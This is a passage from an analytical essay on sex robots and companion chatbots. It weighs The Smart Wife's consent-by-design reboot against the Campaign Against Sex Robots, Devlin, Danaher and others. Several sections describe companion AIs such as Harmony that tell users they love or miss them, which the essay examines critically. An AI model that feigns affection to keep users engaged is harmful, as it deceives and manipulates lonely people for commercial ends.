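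Maines doubts that Strengers and Kennedy have enough baseline data in *The Smart Wife* to say that feminised devices are making people treat each other worse, and she finds their data from before 2000 rather thin for a claim about change. People swore at household equipment long before it could respond to speech. Maines's father-in-law, a millwright, was certain that machinery worked better if one cursed it colourfully. She also asks whether swearing at an industrial robot puts human car workers at risk.

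Strengers and Kennedy can again reply that Harmony, unlike these machines, resembles a woman, and that a habit is more likely to transfer between similar situations. But that doesn't supply the missing baseline, and Maines is right about this. They have a plausible mechanism, which is a reason to run a study, but they state the claim more confidently than a plausible mechanism justifies.

A proper test would measure how users regard and treat women before they start using a companion machine and again some months later, and compare them with similar people who don't use one. This would be hard to do with sex robots because so few people own them. Companion apps have many more users, but a result about an app would apply only loosely to a robot with a body.

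### Frigid Farrah and the problem of programmed refusal

The fourth step, building consent into the design, becomes harder when a robot can refuse. TrueCompanion advertised several personalities for Roxxxy, including one called "Frigid Farrah". Nguyen reports in *Scripting Consenting Fictions in Sex Technology Imaginaries* that the company described Farrah as "reserved and shy" and said that, if touched in a private area, she would probably not be "too appreciative of your advance". In July 2017 journalists read this as an invitation to simulate rape. TrueCompanion replied that nobody should support or encourage rape and that the accusation was "pure conjecture". Its website had stopped working by November 2019.

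The dispute was about a few lines of advertising, which left open what Farrah did if a user carried on. According to the company, Farrah was just shy. The name "Frigid" makes that hard to believe, since it's an insult for a woman who doesn't want sex. But the function itself is uncomfortably close to what reformers recommend. Danaher suggests that a better robot might sometimes refuse at random, and always give a clear yes when it is willing. A user could ignore that robot's refusal just as critics feared he would ignore Farrah's.

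Sparrow turns this into a dilemma. If a robot can refuse, some users will predictably override the refusal, and its designers bear some responsibility for that even if they meant well. If it can't refuse, it represents women as always available, and that idea is one of the myths that excuse rape. Sparrow concludes that there may be no ethical way to design a sex robot modelled on a woman, and suggests making robots that look like machines instead. DeFalco also questions why such a machine should imitate a woman at all.

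Designers could perhaps escape the dilemma by making a refusal end the encounter. An app can do this by closing the scene, but a doll can't. Harmony's software can silence the head, but the body stays where the owner put it. The mythical dummy mode would have had the same defect, since a man who continued with an unresponsive Samantha would be acting out sex with an unconscious woman. Affirmative consent by design therefore suits virtual companions much better than the sex robots Strengers and Kennedy had in mind.

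Users may learn the wrong lesson from even an effective refusal if they see it as something to get past. Nguyen finds the same attitude in technology for human couples. The app Good2Go had one person hand a phone to the other to record consent and choose a level of sobriety, from "Sober" to "Pretty Wasted". Nguyen argues that such products treat consent as an obstacle to get past before sex, and that Farrah goes further by making the violation of a refusal the source of pleasure. He proposes instead that partners maintain consent together throughout. This describes consent between people well, but it is hard to apply to a robot, which has no changing wishes for the user to attend to.

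Kaufman's *Reprogramming consent* (2020), a qualitative content analysis of discussions of the Harmony app on the "Club RealDoll" forum, suggests that the obstacle problem is real. It examined the values the app promoted and the attitudes to consent that users brought to it. Because the affinity system made users earn virtual sex, consent worked like a prize in a game. Kaufman concluded that this format promoted flawed ethics, at odds with respectful sex, but that designers could reprogram the app to make the role of consent clearer. According to a summary by the campaigning site Culture Reframed, some users were angry at having to interact with Harmony first, and others found workarounds.

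The same summary claims that the game has harmful repercussions "in real life". Forum posts can't show that, because they record what people wrote about an app, not how they behaved with partners. People who post on a manufacturer's forum may also differ from other users, and using a robot may differ from using the app, as Kaufman acknowledges. The study does show that a consent feature can fail to achieve its purpose. Harmony made users wait for a yes, as a reformer might want, and some responded by looking for a shortcut.

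Later proposals go beyond teaching users to wait. The philosopher Peeters and the cognitive scientist Haselager have suggested a "consent module" for sex robots, and a robot that cultivates compassion for use in therapy and sex education, according to The College Fix's *‘Divorced from reality,’ says critical law professor*. They recognise that a spoken yes doesn't always mean that a partner is taking part freely. A robot could help a teenager practise asking for consent, and RealDoll's planned spoken lessons about consent might do something similar for adults. Teaching someone to notice a frightened or reluctant yes would be harder. Designers would have to script those responses too, and they would then again be selling a simulation of unwanted sex. In *The Cost of Virtual Connection*, a presentation on AI companions that includes Harmony, Kaufman (2026) also considers policies that would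 hold developers accountable and increase oversight.

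## Intimacy, and whether to ban or redesign sex robots

Strengers and Kennedy worry about affection for machines as well as about consent.

### What machines offer and what they threaten

Strengers and Kennedy's main example of attachment to a machine is ELIZA, the first chatbot, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created in 1966. It played a psychotherapist and turned its users' remarks back on them with questions such as "And how does that make you feel?" They recount that Weizenbaum was surprised, and later dismayed, by how intimately colleagues related to the program. They call ELIZA a "fembot" and a precedent for the smart wife. They also cite Clifford Nass and Corina Yen, who studied how people deal with computers and concluded that an interactive system's success depends on whether we like it and how well it treats us. If that's right, companies have a strong commercial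 reason to build machines that seem fond of their users.

ELIZA shows that attachment requires very little. The program had no body or voice and didn't remember anyone's favourite food. But it is weaker evidence about gender, because a psychotherapist isn't an especially wifely figure and "fembot" is a poor description of a program that exchanged typed messages. People might become just as attached to a companion not designed as a woman.

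Strengers and Kennedy draw their account of the dangers of attachment from Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology. They report her finding that the boundary between humans and machines is weakening, and that as a result people talk to each other less and feel lonelier than ever. Turkle's research covers mobile phones and social networks as well as sociable robots, so it applies to sex robots partly by analogy. The analogy is imperfect because a phone interrupts a conversation between people who are already together, whereas, according to Strengers, most men who acquire a sex robot have no partner to neglect. The risk for these men is that they stop looking for a partner. It would also be hard to tell whether the robot had made them lonely, since lonely people are the most likely to buy one.

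Strengers and Kennedy raise the same risk with Azuma Hikari, the hologram "bride". If she is too good a companion, single people in Japan may not need a human one, and the birth rate could fall further. They also cite the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, who sees a push in Japan to use social and care robots so that women have more time to bear children.

Kennedy and Strengers don't conclude that people should avoid intimacy with machines. They say they are not against "technosexuals", people who include the mechanical in their sexuality, and they describe the smart wife as an ingenious solution to disputes over who does the domestic work. Paxling goes further and argues that we should care for smart wives as "beloved, relational artefacts". This might discourage people from abusing them, but it is hard to reconcile with Turkle's worry. Manufacturers would also benefit if customers thought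 they had a duty to love the product.

### Levy's welcome

David Levy, who wrote *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), is the best-known enthusiast. Heim (2024), in *Sexrobotik und kapitalistische Geschlechterverhältnisse*, quotes a later passage in which Levy lists what most people want in a spouse and says software will probably be able to provide it. Levy says the robots will be patient, kind, loving, truthful and uncomplaining, and won't be jealous, rude or easily angered, "unless of course you want them to be".

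Levy argues that if these qualities make a good spouse and a robot can have them, a robot can be a good spouse. His list closely follows St Paul's description of love in the First Letter to the Corinthians, but it turns Paul's instructions on how people should love into a description of what customers will get. The list is also very nearly a specification for the smart wife, including the optional jealousy. Two of its items conflict, at least for now, because a truthful machine without feelings could not tell its owner that it loved him.

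### Richardson's call for a ban

Levy also compared buying a sex robot with paying a prostitute. Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist and professor of the ethics and culture of robots and AI at De Montfort University, based her opposition to sex robots on that comparison. She argues in *The Asymmetrical ‘Relationship’* that men who buy sex treat the seller as a thing rather than as a human subject, and that a robot designed on that model would make this way of relating to people look legitimate. In September 2015 she and Erik Billing launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots.

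The campaign's leaders told FiLiA in the interview *Who's Afraid of Sex Robots?* (2021) that it wants to abolish sex robots in the form of women and girls. The campaign changed its name that year to the Campaign Against Porn Robots. In *Man-Made Women*, Richardson and Odlind (2022) argue that nobody can have sex with an object because sex is a mutual act between human beings.

Most critics say that sex robots will cause harm, so they need evidence about users. Richardson instead told FiLiA that the harm is "buried in the very object itself". In her view, nobody would have thought of a sex robot if men had recognised women as human beings, so it makes no difference whether an owner is gentle with his robot. Nor do male models change her view, because she regards them as tokens that sell mainly to gay men. Her interviewer, the anti-sex-trade campaigner Luba Fein, asked whether robots might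 at least draw clients away from prostitution. Richardson replied that they would only give men more ways to abuse women, and said that in Germany men could already choose between a woman and a doll.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that an object's origin determines what it must always mean. Richardson, to her credit, applies this assumption consistently. She thinks women should throw away their vibrators because, on a disputed account, doctors developed them to treat hysteria and so make women more available to men. Fein disagreed. Charlotta Odlind, the campaign's manager, offered the better distinction that sellers give sex dolls names, sisters and a subject they study at university, whereas nobody sells a vibrator as Derek, who loves rugby. This is a good reason to object to dolls that stand in for women, and it doesn't require objecting to sex machines in general.

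It's also unclear what a ban would prohibit. Fein asked whether the law should target development, production, marketing or purchase, and Richardson responded by saying more about the harm. Sinziana Gutiu shares much of Richardson's analysis but rejects a total ban because it would conflict with freedom of expression, innovation and research. She would let women sue if the spread of sex robots harmed them.

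### Devlin: a machine that doesn't look like a woman

The computer scientist Kate Devlin replied to the campaign within days with *In defence of sex machines* (2015). She accepts that society already has enough trouble with sexism and sexual objectification, but opposes a ban. Two years later she told Wilton, in *Beyond sex robots*, that the existing products were "dolls made by men, for men", with a hypersexualised female body as the default.

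Devlin's remedy is to give up the humanlike body. In a keynote abstract for the International Congress on Love and Sex with Robots, she points out that recreating people is difficult and expensive, and that robot makers do it in a reductive form, while designers of sex toys have moved away from copying the body. She also says people can form emotional bonds with robots that have no realistic features. People's attachment to ELIZA, a text-only chatbot, supports this claim. Devlin helped run an event at Goldsmiths, University of London, where 50 people built 14 prototypes of intimate technology in its first year, which suggests that there is no shortage of ideas.

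Devlin and Richardson disagree less than their quarrel suggests, because the stated target of Richardson's campaign is robots in the form of women and girls, and Devlin's machines wouldn't have that form. Sparrow also suggested robots that look like machines, to avoid the problem of programmed refusal. Devlin's proposal doesn't address Turkle's worry, because a person could still withdraw from other people into the company of something shaped like a cushion.

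### Danaher and the lesson of feminist pornography

Danaher, in *Building better sex robots*, compares the dispute with the feminist arguments over pornography that began around 1980. Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin wanted women to be able to sue over the harm that pornography did to them. Other feminists answered that women enjoy sexual images too, and that the remedy for bad pornography was to make better pornography. Danaher identifies three ways in which they tried to do this, and applies each to robots:

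- Content. The director Candida Royalle made films that dwelt on tenderness and on faces, with women of all ages. A robot maker could likewise offer more varied bodies, including male ones, and drop the pornographic script.
- Process. Tristan Taormino lets performers help decide what she will film and with whom. For robots, this means involving women in design and distribution.
- Context. Some scholars argue that even very objectifying material can be feminist if people sell and watch it in a setting that takes women's views seriously. For robots, Danaher has in mind public discussion and research on how to make their effects better.

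Danaher thinks process and context probably matter more than content, partly because some women like fantasies of domination and a rule about acceptable content would stereotype them. But a process test can be too easy to pass. One Canadian award for feminist pornography accepted any film that a woman had helped produce, write or direct. RealDoll's new robots might already meet that standard, since the company's president, Sue Ennis, is a woman.

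The comparison also fails in an important respect, because sex robots involve no performers. Danaher's best evidence is the testimony of performers such as Nina Hartley, who describe their work as a positive choice and a way to share their ideas about sex. The absence of performers removes one of the main objections to pornography, that performers are abused, but it also means feminist sex robots lack the testimony that made feminist pornography persuasive.

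### Where Strengers and Kennedy stand

Strengers and Kennedy agree with much of Richardson's diagnosis of the present market but, like Danaher, want to redesign the machines. Rottenberg describes their proposed reboot as a pragmatic choice because they don't call for eliminating smart wives or abolishing "exploitative neoliberal capitalism". She finds their critique somewhat predictable but thinks they make a good case for attempting the reboot.

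Kennedy and Strengers' general argument against giving up smart wives works badly for sex robots. In a talk summarised in the Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy on The Smart Wife*, they say it is unrealistic to ask people to "divorce" smart wives already in their phones, televisions and speakers, and that the pressure should be on companies and regulators instead. But hardly anyone owns a sex robot, so a government could ban them without disrupting many homes. The stronger reason for redesigning sex robots is that Kennedy and Strengers object to the machines' character, which designers can change.

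### What the reboot would change

Paxling lists the main elements of the "manifesta" as queering the smart wife's gender, changing who codes her, bringing more women into technology, and embedding affirmative consent and ethical guidelines. Strengers and Kennedy expect women to gain a safer environment and sexual liberation on their own terms, and other genders to benefit too.

Maaike van der Horst and Anna Puzio think queering sex robots should mean more than adding genders, ages, skin colours and body shapes. In their abstract, reprinted in the University of Twente's *UT Philosophy PhD candidate Maaike van der Horst co-authors new article* (2026), they accept the criticism that today's robots are heteronormative and misogynistic. They draw on queer Lacanian psychoanalysis, in which no object ever fully satisfies desire, and on new materialism, which treats physical things as active in their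 own right, much as DeFalco does. Their doubt about diversity seems justified in Harmony's case, because an owner with more bodies to choose from would still be ordering a partner from a menu.

Oliver Bendel, a philosopher of technology, replied in June 2026. In his abstract, quoted in Robophilosophy's *On Queer Sex Robots* (2026), he calls the article a valuable contribution but says that he and Tanja Kubes had already developed several of its supposedly new ideas, including the criticism of humanlike imitation. His complaint is about credit, in which he has a personal stake, but he and Kubes did publish chapters on the subject in 2020, the year of *The Smart Wife*, so designers have had such proposals for some time.

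Changing who writes the code takes money as well as recruitment. Devlin told Wilton that venture capital funds often have vice clauses that forbid investment in adult businesses, which leaves start-ups dependent on individual investors. A woman with a better design may therefore struggle to build it, while established doll companies can fund their robots from doll sales.

"Sexual liberation on women's terms" is the hardest element to design for. At a minimum it would mean products that women want, but women disagree about what they want. Danaher retells a story from the gender scholar Jane Ward, who asked Ariel Levy, a critic of "raunch culture", what she wanted women to find sexy. Levy laughed and said it wasn't for her to say. A company designing a feminist sex robot would have to answer that question or let each customer decide, which is roughly what Harmony's app does now.

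### A redesigned companion at work

Suppose a man comes home after a bad day, tells his companion machine to say that it loves him, and then asks for sex. A compliant machine like Harmony would say that it loved him and had missed him, and would agree to sex if he had used it enough.

A machine that followed the reboot proposed in The Smart Wife would have no female body or voice by default, and women would have helped to decide what it did. If a man told it about his bad day, it would respond kindly without pretending to have missed him. It would ask whether he wanted to talk or have sex, and wait for a clear answer. If he became abusive, it would end the session and switch itself off. Because it works by moving, it could withdraw in a way that a doll can't. It wouldn't reward him for using it longer. Sensible ethical guidelines would also keep the recording of him describing his day on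 the device.

The reboot calls for both affirmative consent and less humanlike designs, and these two proposals are in tension. Affirmative consent makes sense for a machine that represents a person, because the user is rehearsing how to treat people. This reason weakens as the machine becomes less humanlike, and it doesn't apply to a vibrator. Designers may therefore have to choose between a humanlike robot that models consent and a less humanlike one that doesn't need to. The second seems safer, because it doesn't depend on users learning the right lesson.

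Strengers's university has tried something similar. Monash University's *Future Sex* (2022) describes a pod at a Melbourne festival in May 2022 where visitors could customise the personality of a prototype called Anna-bot and talk to it. The organisers wanted to challenge expectations from popular culture and promote equity and consent in design. Such an exhibit can make people think about sex robots, but it can't show whether anyone would want to own Anna-bot.

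### Would buyers want it, and would it be enough?

Existing customers probably wouldn't want redesigned robots. Harmony's users complained about having to earn its consent and looked for workarounds. Danaher notes that RealDoll's founder would make more varied bodies to order, but that these cost extra and were a minority of sales. He also concedes that feminist pornography has remained a niche. He is still hopeful because people began arguing about sex robots before companies could really build them, whereas feminist pornographers faced an established industry. That is still partly true in 2026, when RealDoll's new robots are being tested by 12 people.

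The reboot might appeal more to people who don't buy sex robots now, especially women. Regulation could also make it work, because buyers couldn't switch to a more submissive model if every seller had to follow the same rule. That rule would be a partial ban, so banning and redesigning sex robots are less opposed than either side suggests.

Advocates of a ban would say that allowing even later versions of Anna-bot concedes too much, because a man would still be buying a partner. This objection seems right about any robot that looks and talks like a woman, even one that can refuse, but it is much less convincing about a device that nobody would mistake for a woman. If Strengers and Kennedy extended queering to such devices, they could accept most of the campaign's complaint and still keep the machines.

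Maines thinks it is unclear how a feminist reboot would reduce the risks of smart technology, some of which, such as hacking and stalking, have little to do with gender. These risks are serious for intimate devices, and Devlin counted at least three security flaws in smart sex toys in one year. Having more women on the design team wouldn't stop a server from leaking data. Strict data guidelines might, but they would be just as useful for a device with a man's name.

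In March 2023 Kennedy joined a sex toy designer and the founder of a sexual wellness brand for a discussion released as The Philosophy of Sex's *Live at MPavilion* (2023). The organisers had asked in MPavilion's *Would you kiss a robot?* why technological solutions so often feel like "a bandaid" for deeper problems of intimacy. The question applies to the reboot too, because a better companion might do a lonely man less harm but still leave him lonely.

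### Companion chatbots

Much of the case for a reboot applies more easily to companion chatbots than to sex robots, because a company can change a chatbot's personality for every user with one update. The objection to servitude also applies to chatbots, as it does to Realbotix's tabletop robots, even though neither has a pornographic body.

Companion chatbots and sex robots are also converging. According to Robophilosophy, Bendel was to argue at a symposium in Montreal in April 2026 that future intimate technology will combine conversational AI with a physical presence people can touch and hold. RealDoll's plan to let owners import their existing chatbot companions fits this prediction. If it holds, app developers will have decided the character of many sex robots before anyone builds the bodies, so a reboot would have to start with the apps.

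Gender is probably the easier part to change. A developer could give a chatbot a neutral name and voice and still design it to say that it misses its user whenever he logs off. That would address the complaint about stereotypes but not Turkle's about loneliness. A study that tested the carry-over claim could also test Turkle's if it compared users with equally lonely non-users.
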